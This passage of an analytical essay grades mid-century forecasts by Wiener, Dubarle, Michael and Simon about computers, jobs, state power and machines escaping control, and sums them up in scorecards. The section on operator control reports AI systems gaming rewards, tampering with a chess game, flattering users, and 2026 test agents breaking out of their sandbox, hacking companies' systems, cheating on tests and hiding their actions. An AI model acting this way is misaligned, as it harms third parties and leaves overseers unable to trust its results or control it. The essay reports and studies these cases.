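Dubarle's doubts about prediction have held up well. In a test organised by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives had turned out at age 15. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. Even the best models were inaccurate, and they did only slightly better than a simple formula using four facts. The outcomes included school grades and eviction, which depend less on other people's moves than politics does.

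His idea about unawareness also has some support. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, and found that most of them change the subject or cheer for the country instead of arguing with critics. In a study of about 1,800 Beijing students, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave nearly 1,000 of them free software for getting past internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. But when the experimenters temporarily encouraged students to look at foreign news, many kept reading it afterward, and their political views changed. They had lacked interest more than access, which fits his idea of *inconscience*.

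In democracies, campaigns have tried to steer opinion with targeted advertising, but the measured effects are small. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, regardless of who saw it.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested whether advertisements change opinions more when a different one is chosen for each kind of person. Targeting increased the effect by about 70%, so if an ordinary advertisement moved opinion by one point, a targeted one would move it by 1.7. The increase was mostly on one of the two issues they studied, and using more than one characteristic of a person to choose the advertisement added nothing.

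Results outside the laboratory are similar. In 2020 a campaign spent $8.9 million showing advertisements against Donald Trump to two million voters in five swing states. It had no detectable effect on overall turnout, though it seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 percentage points among Biden leaners and lower it by 0.3 points among Trump leaners. Such effects could decide a very close election, but the other side can advertise too.

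AI may persuade people more effectively. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video advertisements. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. The chatbots persuaded mainly by presenting many factual claims, and the more persuasive chatbots were less accurate. Information about people mattered much less in these experiments than the supply of arguments, whereas Dubarle and Michael had both supposed that such information would be the source of power over people. However, most voters have no reason to debate politics at length with a chatbot.

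### Averages and people

Michael's fear that planners would lose sight of the individual came true in Australia. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for welfare overpayments through its Robodebt scheme, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system therefore flagged their benefits as overpaid. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

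Michael also thought that laypeople could not judge such systems. But welfare recipients and their lawyers worked out what was wrong with this one, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that debts based on averaging were unlawful. A model of nuclear war or the economy is much harder to check, so people rely on rival experts, such as those at the Congressional Budget Office. Congress set up the office in 1974 so that it would not have to depend on the president's figures.

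### The same machines in other hands

None of these writers expected ordinary people to own computers. Personal computers spread in the 1980s and gave people access to encryption that governments could not easily break. In 1993 the US government proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the government hold the keys. It gave up after a few years of opposition. In 2016 WhatsApp began encrypting all messages for its billion users. Governments still get around encryption with spyware or by demanding access. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for stored data from British customers after such a demand.

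The internet has also helped protesters. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova found that in Russian cities where 10% more people used the social network VK, 19% more people joined the 2011 protests, but that VK also increased support for the government.

Governments seem to have adapted to the internet as well as protesters have. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and within a week protesters had forced the prime minister out and were discussing his replacement on the chat service Discord. When protests spread in Iran in January 2026, the government cut most of the country off from the internet while its forces killed thousands of people. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has found that the success rate of nonviolent uprisings fell from about 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% in the 2010s.

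### What nearly all of them missed

Michael based his forecast on the price of computers in 1962, much as Leavitt and Whisler had. When the price fell, companies could keep files on whole populations too. By his deadline of 1982, American credit bureaux had computer records on tens of millions of people. Today more than three billion people use one of Meta's services every day. They hand over their information in return for a free service funded by advertising, so nobody had to survey them.

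He did foresee parts of this. He expected small firms to buy information from specialist companies, and thought Congress might end up leaving policy to private organisations such as the RAND Corporation. Dubarle, writing in French, referred to several knowing players, where Wiener's English has a single skilled player, but Dubarle still reserved the winning position for the state. Wiener's wording covers companies best. In the first edition of his book, he criticised "Strong Men in Business" alongside fascists and governments.

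Corporate data has added to state power more than it has replaced it. Some programmes that Snowden disclosed obtained users' messages from Google, Microsoft and other companies. American intelligence agencies also buy data that companies collect through phone apps, and this data can reveal where people have been.

### AI and the number of people needed

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, plus informers, for a population of 16 million. AI can read messages, recognise faces and summarise files far more cheaply than people can. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users seemed to be working on a tool to monitor protests in the West for Chinese security services. London's police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result, with ten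 false alerts.

Americans are also arguing again, as they did in 1966, about whether federal agencies should pool their data. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with one another. That August the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 people, and in November a federal judge blocked further sharing.

Control over AI itself is concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019, and that three-quarters of it was in the United States. Their sample covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Anyone can download some strong models, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but few organisations can afford to train one.

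A dispute in February 2026 showed how much a government may now depend on an AI company. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two went to court.

Rulers have needed soldiers, clerks and programmers to carry out their orders, and this has limited their power because those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this limit and let a very small group seize power, though no government has yet fallen this way. Wiener had warned that a block of human beings could use machines to increase their control over everyone else, and in this scenario the block is only a handful of people.

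### A quantity nobody can count

These forecasts are the hardest to grade because control, unlike unemployment, has no agreed measure. The closest available is an index of how democratic countries are, such as the one published by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden. According to that index, democracy spread from the 1970s until the early 2000s and then declined, and in 2024 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies. Computers became cheaper and more common throughout both periods, so the index provides little evidence about their effect.

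Secrecy also affects how forecasts are graded. USA Today reported in 2006 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records, but the government did not confirm it until after Snowden's disclosures. Anyone grading Michael's forecasts in 2012 would have had to rely on unconfirmed reports, and anyone grading them today presumably has the same problem with other secret activities.

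Wiener's 1948 claim that the new science would help to concentrate power has to be set aside as unclear, because states and companies gained new powers while individuals gained computers and encryption. Dubarle's two conditions for making people predictable are also unclear. Xinjiang fits them only if frightened obedience counts as leaving decisions to leaders. Otherwise, it is a third way to make people predictable. Dubarle described a World State only as a risk, but events have gone the other way. The United Nations has grown from 58 members when he wrote to 193 now, and it is hard to name anyone who prevented a world government by heeding him.

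| Claim | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No *machine à gouverner* in the very near future (Dubarle, 1948) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| A state with such a machine beats every other player (Dubarle, 1948) | No mark | No mark | No mark |
| People's reactions keep prediction unstable (Dubarle, 1948) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| Only unawareness or deference can stabilise it (Dubarle, 1948) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
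| Risk of a World State (Dubarle, 1948) | Miss | No mark | No mark |
| New science helps to concentrate power (Wiener, 1948) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| People use such machines to control others (Wiener, 1954) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| Government bases decisions on information the public cannot see (Michael, 1962) | Hit | No mark | Hit |
| Only government holds the data to analyse a whole society (Michael, 1962) | Miss | No mark | Miss |
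| Laypeople cannot judge computer-based policy (Michael, 1962) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Planners lose sight of the individual (Michael, 1962) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| A governing élite that the public accepts by 1982 (Michael, 1962) | Miss | No mark | Miss |
| Cybersyn moves power to the workers (Beer, 1973) | No mark | No mark | No mark |

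## Did machines escape their operators' purposes?

In 1954 Wiener worried mainly about what people would do with machines, which still seemed to him too crude to be dangerous themselves. Six years later, in an article in *Science*, he argued that a machine could do great damage without anyone meaning harm. It might pursue its goal so fast that its operators would realize too late that they had given it the wrong one. This may be his most influential warning today. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used a sentence from the article to explain value alignment, the problem of giving machines objectives that match people's own.

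### The program that beat its author

Wiener had made parts of this argument before 1960. In a newspaper article he drafted in 1949, quoted by the newsletter Pessimists Archive, he warned that machines would do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do". In 1954 he used chess to explain how a learning machine might go wrong. Unless its designer builds in the rules of chess as constraints it cannot change, the machine may turn "without notice" into one that does something other than play chess. But he thought it was still too early to build a chess machine that learned.

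By 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program that learned. It looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position, assuming that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of things that help a player, such as having more pieces, and the program learned by changing the weights based on experience. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gave an example with three weights, for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, a move that gains one unit of command scores 10 and beats a move that gains three pieces, which scores 6. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the scores are 9 and 12, so the program takes the pieces instead.

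In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, the program played better than the person who wrote it. Five months after that paper was published, Wiener gave the lecture that became his *Science* article.

### Why an off switch may not be enough

Wiener disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which led many to conclude that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He argued that the checkers program used tactics, and even weights, that nobody had foreseen. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task.

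Wiener then applied his theory of feedback to the operator. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An operator with a switch is equally helpless if he does not know what the machine is doing. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

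None of this matters if the machine is doing what people want, so Wiener gave two examples of goals that sound right but aren't. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine has to learn from war games, because training it on real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points while destroying the country. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere in time, "the purpose put into the machine" has to be what they actually want, not just something that resembles it.

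The examples vary in quality. The one about bottles is weak, because anyone could see the bottles piling up and six months is plenty of time to notice. In 2001 Cisco, a network-equipment maker famous for its up-to-the-minute ordering systems, wrote off more than $2 billion of stock, but its managers, rather than those systems, had decided to buy it.

The checkers program was also weaker evidence than Wiener made it sound, so his case in 1960 rested almost entirely on reasoning. He wrote that such machines "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control, but Samuel had lost only some games and could switch off the computer at any time. Samuel was no expert at checkers either, and after more practice he could beat the program again. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people later exaggerated the program's single win against a human player,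 Robert Nealey, in a publicised 1962 match.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He accepted that a machine might change its own rules, but only after somebody had told it how. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

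Samuel's own checkers program supports this reply but also shows what it leaves out. He had programmed it to count having more pieces than the opponent as an advantage. In 1959 he noted that if he reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at giving them away. The program would still be following its instructions exactly, as Samuel said, but if a careless programmer had reversed the sign by mistake, it would be getting better at the opposite of what the programmer wanted, as Wiener feared.

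This mistake happened at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model on people's ratings of its text. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had given their lowest marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only that. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

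Samuel spent much of his reply denying that machines have a will, although Wiener's main argument does not depend on their having one. Wiener had invited this response by comparing advanced machines to a clever Greek slave who dominates his Roman master, and by writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". But a slave already has wishes of his own, and nothing in Samuel's checkers program suggested that a machine would acquire any.

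Wiener answered Samuel's point about programmers in 1964. He agreed that everything the checkers program did was "built into it" in one sense, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its habits, he would have had no trouble beating it. Program behaviour has since become harder to foresee, because nobody writes a neural network's habits by hand. Samuel's claim therefore has to be set aside. He could still say that every habit derives from human instructions, but then no behaviour could count against the claim. If he meant that machines do what their programmers want, the reversed sign is enough to refute him.

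### A handle to take over

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that a wrong goal is most dangerous when a machine runs the whole process and nobody can inspect it until the end. People usually get what they want in stages and compare each stage with what they expected, so they can turn back. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had "a handle by which I could take over control".

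Manual controls don't help an operator who isn't watching. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a steering wheel and a paid operator, but the operator was looking at a phone. The car's sensors had first detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the collision.

Two flights by the same Boeing 737 MAX come close to an experiment on Wiener's point. Software on this model pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight. The crew used switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. The next morning, a different crew had the same fault but did not use the switches, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Five months later, a second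 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Boeing had by then told airlines about the switches, and the crew used them, but the plane was already flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

Machines most obviously outpace people in stock markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5% or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. American regulators traced the crash to a fund company's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It would try to sell 9,000 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 100,000, and 18,000 if they had exchanged 200,000.

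As prices fell, high-speed trading firms began buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds. This added no lasting buyers but raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of the same size earlier that year had taken more than five hours. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

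The program had not malfunctioned or learned anything. Its operators had given it a target for volume when they presumably also cared about price, the same kind of mistake as in Wiener's bottle factory example, but played out much faster. The program was not the only cause of the crash, though. The exchange operator CME disputed its importance, and in 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to offences that included placing large orders he intended to cancel. Prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

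Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 fits Samuel's exception for malfunctions. The trading firm had installed new software incorrectly, and its computers sent millions of unwanted orders. The firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Before trading opened, its system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but no one recognised them as a warning. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the machines where it was working properly.

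Wiener also doubted that failsafe devices would help against a danger that nobody had recognised. In the 2010 crash, prices stopped falling when the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Fast price movements triggered the pause whatever their cause, so it worked in a crash that nobody had described beforehand. But the market-wide trading halts of the time did not take effect, because regulators had designed them for larger falls. Whether Wiener was right depends on whether "the danger" means the fall in prices, which exchanges had anticipated, or its particular cause, which they hadn't.

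### Systems that learn the wrong lesson

The market and aviation failures involved fixed programs, but Wiener's main concern was machines that learn. The clearest evidence about them comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In 2016 OpenAI trained such a system on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, catching fire and colliding with other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

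*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found the same kind of error as in the boat game in American health care, where it could hurt people. Hospitals used a program to choose the patients with the greatest medical needs for extra help, but the program predicted who would cost the most. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients whom the program selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The feedback was slow and anyone with the data could have checked the results, so this kind of failure does not depend on speed. People also overlook a wrong goal when the results seem plausible.

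In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, observed a real case of Wiener's chess machine that stops playing chess. The group asked several language models to win against a very strong chess program, and in some games the models tampered with the record of the position instead of trying to win on the board.

Wiener proposed a way to train machines when no one could reduce a goal to rules. In translation, for example, an expert translator should act as a critic and teach the machine by exercises, "as a schoolteacher instructs human pupils". AI companies now train language models in much this way, using ratings from people and from automated graders. But a model trained this way can learn to get high ratings instead of learning to do the task well.

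In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the chatbot had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure whether people liked an answer, not whether it was good for them.

### The agents of 2026

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI software. *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (Insurance Journal, 2026) adds that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and in some cases tried to hide what they had done.

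According to Shepparton News, the agents broke into OpenAI's systems, apparently to cheat on tests or gain more freedom of movement. Agents also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking, such as one involving a spreadsheet. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes the behavior to minor operational mistakes and tasks that were too difficult or even impossible. This closely resembles Wiener's war game. The testers wanted to know what the agents could do, but they measured success by score, and some agents pursued a high score in ways that made the test worthless.

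OpenAI's staff had an off switch, but they also lacked timely information. The company admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, beginning in mid-May. Outside researchers made this public in September. Fortune (2026) then reported that agents had reached 12 more websites. Some requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times and left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

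OpenAI said it had not announced the wiki incident because it resembled ones the company had already shared, Engadget reports. It added that it was time to set standards for when and how to disclose such cases. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that some of their AI systems had gone rogue, according to ITPro.

Samuel could reply that a company gave these agents their tasks, so any plan to break into a website was a subsidiary intention of the kind he had described. That is hard to disprove, but it would make little difference to Hugging Face. The agents' attempts to gain freedom of movement look more like Wiener's disobedient slave, although an agent might seek access only because it helps pass a test. The published cases do not show which explanation is right.

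It is also unclear how common such behaviour is. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found more than 100 solutions to its tasks that it judged to be cheating. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes its cases more persuasive. But calculating a failure rate requires counting the times when nothing went wrong as well as the failures. OpenAI's own investigation also found agents that behaved well.

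It is not clear that understanding of AI models is catching up with their capability. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations, this text was substantially less revealing for its Astra model than for the previous model. Wiener predicted in 1960 that designers of learning machines would lack an effective understanding of many of the steps behind the machines' conclusions.

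### The button nobody handed over

The worst outcome Wiener described, learning machines controlling the decision to launch nuclear weapons, has not happened, though he thought it "quite in the cards." In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said he would be surprised if nobody was considering it, and that leaving the matter to "Tin Mike" was foolish. He wanted computers to calculate the consequences of pressing the button, and especially to indicate when not to press it.

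No government is publicly known to have let a learning machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system in the 1980s that could transmit launch orders after an attack had killed its leaders, but it kept officers in the launch process. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported it as a false alarm. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces had their own reasons to avoid a machine that could start a war by mistake, so it is hard to attribute this restraint to Wiener's warning.

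Machines have not come to dominate humanity either. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, preferred the calmer Wiener of those years, who thought computers threatened people only with "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He thought the later Wiener had an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable judgment of Wiener's whole argument in 1981, but it is now reasonable only about his fear that machines would dominate humanity. The trading crash and the runaway agents are small compared with what Wiener feared, and in every case people regained control within minutes, days or months.

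In 1964, Wiener did not think machines would seize power. He told an interviewer that they would not learn more than people for a long time, "if ever", and that the real danger was intellectual laziness. If people were no longer smarter than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. In 1960 he had written only that the machines' dominance would come "nearer and nearer" as they improved. No observation so far can show how near that dominance is, so the claim cannot yet be judged.

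Wiener's claims about how machines go wrong have held up much better, but they were easier to get right. He said only that these failures could happen, so a few clear cases are enough to confirm them. He still deserves credit because Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was the leading example of a machine that learned, published a rebuttal within months.

| Claim | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
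| Learning machines use strategies their makers did not foresee (Wiener, 1960) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| Machines act too fast for operators to know when to stop them (Wiener, 1960) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| A machine meets its stated goal at the expense of what people wanted (Wiener, 1960) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| Learning machines control the launch of nuclear weapons (Wiener, 1960) | Miss | No mark | No mark |
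| Dominance by machines comes nearer as they improve (Wiener, 1960) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Failsafe devices do little against unrecognised dangers (Wiener, 1964) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Machines carry out only their programmers' intentions (Samuel, 1960) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |

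## The combined score and what explains the misses

Wiener correctly predicted several ways machines fail, but he was badly wrong about mass unemployment. The other writers had similarly mixed records. As a group, they usually foresaw the direction of change but seldom its size or date.

### The scorecard

The forecasts contain 74 separate claims. Thirteen are too vague to grade. Six have never had a proper test, for example because Wiener's great war never came or because nobody has built Dubarle's machine. The other 55 have at least one mark. A dash means no mark.

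| Group | Claim | Author | Year | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | New control tools established in 10–20 years | Wiener | 1950 | Hit | – | Partial |
| Technology | Factories without employees | Wiener | 1949 | Hit | – | – |
| Technology | Automatic car assembly line | Wiener | 1949 | Hit | Miss | – |
| Technology | Control computers for a few thousand dollars | Wiener | 1954 | Hit | Hit | – |
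| Technology | Programming a minor, one-time cost | Wiener | 1954 | Miss | – | – |
| Technology | No judgement-replacing machines in small shops | Wiener | 1954 | Miss | – | – |
| Technology | Brain stays ahead at some level | Wiener | 1960 | Hit | – | – |
| Technology | Master chess in 10–25 years | Wiener's friends | 1960 | Hit | – | Hit |
| Technology | World chess champion in 10 years | Simon and Newell | 1957 | Hit | – | Miss |
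| Technology | Important theorem in 10 years | Simon and Newell | 1957 | Hit | – | Miss |
| Technology | Most psychological theories as programs in 10 years | Simon and Newell | 1957 | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Technology | Brain's problem-solving duplicated in 10 years | Simon | 1960 | Hit | – | Miss |
| Technology | Eyes, hands and legs take longer | Simon | 1960 | Hit | – | – |
| Technology | Any human work in 20 years | Simon | 1960 | Hit | Partial | Miss |
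| Technology | Middle-level thinking in 20 years | Michael | 1962 | Hit | – | Miss |
| Total jobs | Unemployment crisis in 10–20 years | Wiener | 1949 | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Total jobs | Depression worse than the 1930s | Wiener | 1950 | Miss | Miss | – |
| Total jobs | 7.5 million workers replaced in 10 years | Gulick | About 1950 | – | Miss | – |
| Total jobs | Productivity growth speeds up | Ad Hoc Committee | 1964 | Miss | – | Miss |
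| Total jobs | No significant private job creation | Ad Hoc Committee | 1964 | Miss | – | – |
| Total jobs | No substantial fall in Black unemployment | Ad Hoc Committee | 1964 | Miss | – | – |
| Total jobs | Link between jobs and incomes breaks | Ad Hoc Committee | 1964 | Miss | – | – |
| Total jobs | No lasting mass unemployment | Simon | 1966 | Hit | – | – |
| Total jobs | Family income of $14,000 in 1986 | Simon | 1966 | Hit | Miss | Miss |
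| Total jobs | Family income of $28,000 in 2006 | Simon | 1966 | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Total jobs | Productivity growth not much above 2.8% to 1975 | National Commission | 1966 | Hit | – | Hit |
| Workers | Routine decisions lose value | Wiener | 1948 | Hit | – | – |
| Workers | Demand for repetitive factory labour ceases | Wiener | 1954 | Hit | Miss | – |
| Workers | Manual and white-collar work both affected | Wiener | 1954 | Hit | – | – |
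| Workers | Routine office jobs disappear | Michael | 1962 | Hit | Miss | Partial |
| Workers | Shops need fewer clerks | Michael | 1962 | Miss | – | Miss |
| Workers | Computers identify fingerprints | Michael | 1962 | Hit | – | Hit |
| Workers | Bank tellers eliminated | Michael | 1962 | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Workers | Services cannot absorb displaced workers | Michael | 1962 | Miss | – | Miss |
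| Workers | Professionals stay overworked | Michael | 1962 | Hit | – | Hit |
| Workers | Only a moderate need for more professionals | Michael | 1962 | Miss | – | – |
| Workers | Less hiring more than more firing | Michael | 1962 | Hit | – | – |
| Management | Planning moves to specialists | Leavitt and Whisler | 1958 | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| Management | Middle management splits | Leavitt and Whisler | 1958 | Hit | – | Hit |
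| Management | Line between top and middle hardens | Leavitt and Whisler | 1958 | Miss | – | Miss |
| Management | Fewer middle managers | Leavitt and Whisler | 1958 | Miss | – | Miss |
| Management | Workers shift towards design and service | Simon | 1960 | Hit | – | Hit |
| Management | Demise or downgrading of middle managers | Michael | 1962 | Miss | – | Miss |
| Power | No *machine à gouverner* soon | Dubarle | 1948 | Hit | – | – |
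| Power | People's reactions upset predictions | Dubarle | 1948 | Hit | – | – |
| Power | Risk of a World State | Dubarle | 1948 | Miss | – | – |
| Power | People use such machines to control others | Wiener | 1954 | Hit | – | – |
| Power | Government relies on information the public cannot see | Michael | 1962 | Hit | – | Hit |
| Power | Only government holds data on a whole society | Michael | 1962 | Miss | – | Miss |
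| Power | Planners lose sight of the individual | Michael | 1962 | Hit | – | – |
| Power | A governing élite that the public accepts | Michael | 1962 | Miss | – | Miss |
| Operator control | Machines use unforeseen strategies | Wiener | 1960 | Hit | – | – |
| Operator control | Machines act too fast to stop | Wiener | 1960 | Hit | – | – |
| Operator control | Machines meet the stated goal but not the real one | Wiener | 1960 | Hit | – | – |
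| Operator control | Learning machines control nuclear launch | Wiener | 1960 | Miss | – | – |

These are the hits in each group, out of the marks given:

| Group | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 13 of 15 | 1 of 4 (1 partial) | 1 of 8 (1 partial) |
| Total jobs | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Workers | 7 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 6 (1 partial) |
| Management | 3 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 6 |
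| Power | 5 of 8 | – | 1 of 3 |
| Operator control | 3 of 4 | – | – |
| All | 35 of 54 (65%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |

The comparison favors direction, because a predicted change that never happened counts as a miss on every measure. A fairer comparison uses only the 35 changes that did happen. The forecasts gave dates for 18 of these. Eight happened on time, two were late but close enough for a partial hit, and eight were later still. The forecasts gave sizes for nine, and only Wiener's price for a control computer was right.

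Claims about how a change would work did best. There are arguably nine, and all but the one about programming costs were right about direction, compared with 60% of the other 45 claims marked for direction. Wiener made six of the nine, on programming costs, routine decisions, white-collar work and three ways machines escape their operators' control. Simon thought that manual work would be harder to automate than mental work, Michael that firms would hire less rather than fire more, and Dubarle that people's reactions would upset predictions.

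However, anyone choosing those nine forecasts in 2026 already knows how they turned out. Wiener's account of how automation would cause a depression and Michael's belief that services could not absorb displaced workers also describe how something works, and including them lowers the score from 8 of 9 to 8 of 11. Three of the eight hits said only that something could happen.

Forecasts about the machines themselves were better on direction than forecasts about their effects. Technology forecasts scored 13 of 15, against 19 of 35 for jobs, management and power together. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found the same difference in earlier American predictions. But the technology forecasts did worse on dates, with 1 hit in 8 against 7 in 20 for the effects. Several of the effects that arrived on time, such as overworked professionals and government secrecy,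 already existed when the forecaster wrote.

Simon shows the contrast between directions and dates most clearly. He got all ten directions right, including the three he shares with Newell, but only one of eight dates. Wiener got 12 of 17 directions right and Michael 7 of 14. The Ad Hoc Committee, which had the least technical knowledge, got none of its four right.

### How far to trust the percentages

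A few forecasts could reasonably have been graded differently. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work counts as a hit, although they still cannot do all of it. The hit for Michael's claim about planners rests largely on one Australian welfare scheme, and there is little evidence about the middle managers who supposedly lost ground. Some of the misses are also debatable. Black unemployment rose again after falling in the 1960s, and Dubarle's World State and Wiener's nuclear launch were arguably only possibilities, not predictions.

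| Change to the grades | Direction hits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 54 | 65% |
| The three doubtful hits become misses | 32 of 54 | 59% |
| The three doubtful misses become hits | 38 of 54 | 70% |
| Every direction set aside as unclear becomes a miss | 35 of 68 | 51% |
| Every direction set aside as unclear becomes a hit | 49 of 68 | 72% |

Three more hits on date would raise its score only to 39%, still well below direction. The ranking of date above size is much less secure, because three more hits on size would raise its score to 31%, above date. In the smallest group, operator control, changing one grade would move the score from 75% to either 50% or 100%.

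The claims also overlap. Simon's two income forecasts rest on one assumption about growth, Michael's forecast about managers draws on Leavitt and Whisler, and the three hits on operator control come from one article. If all 54 direction marks were independent and a random sample of such forecasts, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 76%. If the overlap leaves the equivalent of 27 independent claims, the interval widens to about 46% to 80%. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the claims are not a random sample.

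The evidence therefore doesn't support a more precise score than "about two-thirds right on direction." Finding out which methods or time spans produce better forecasts takes far more cases. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to check at least 400 for that purpose.

### Other forecasters of the period

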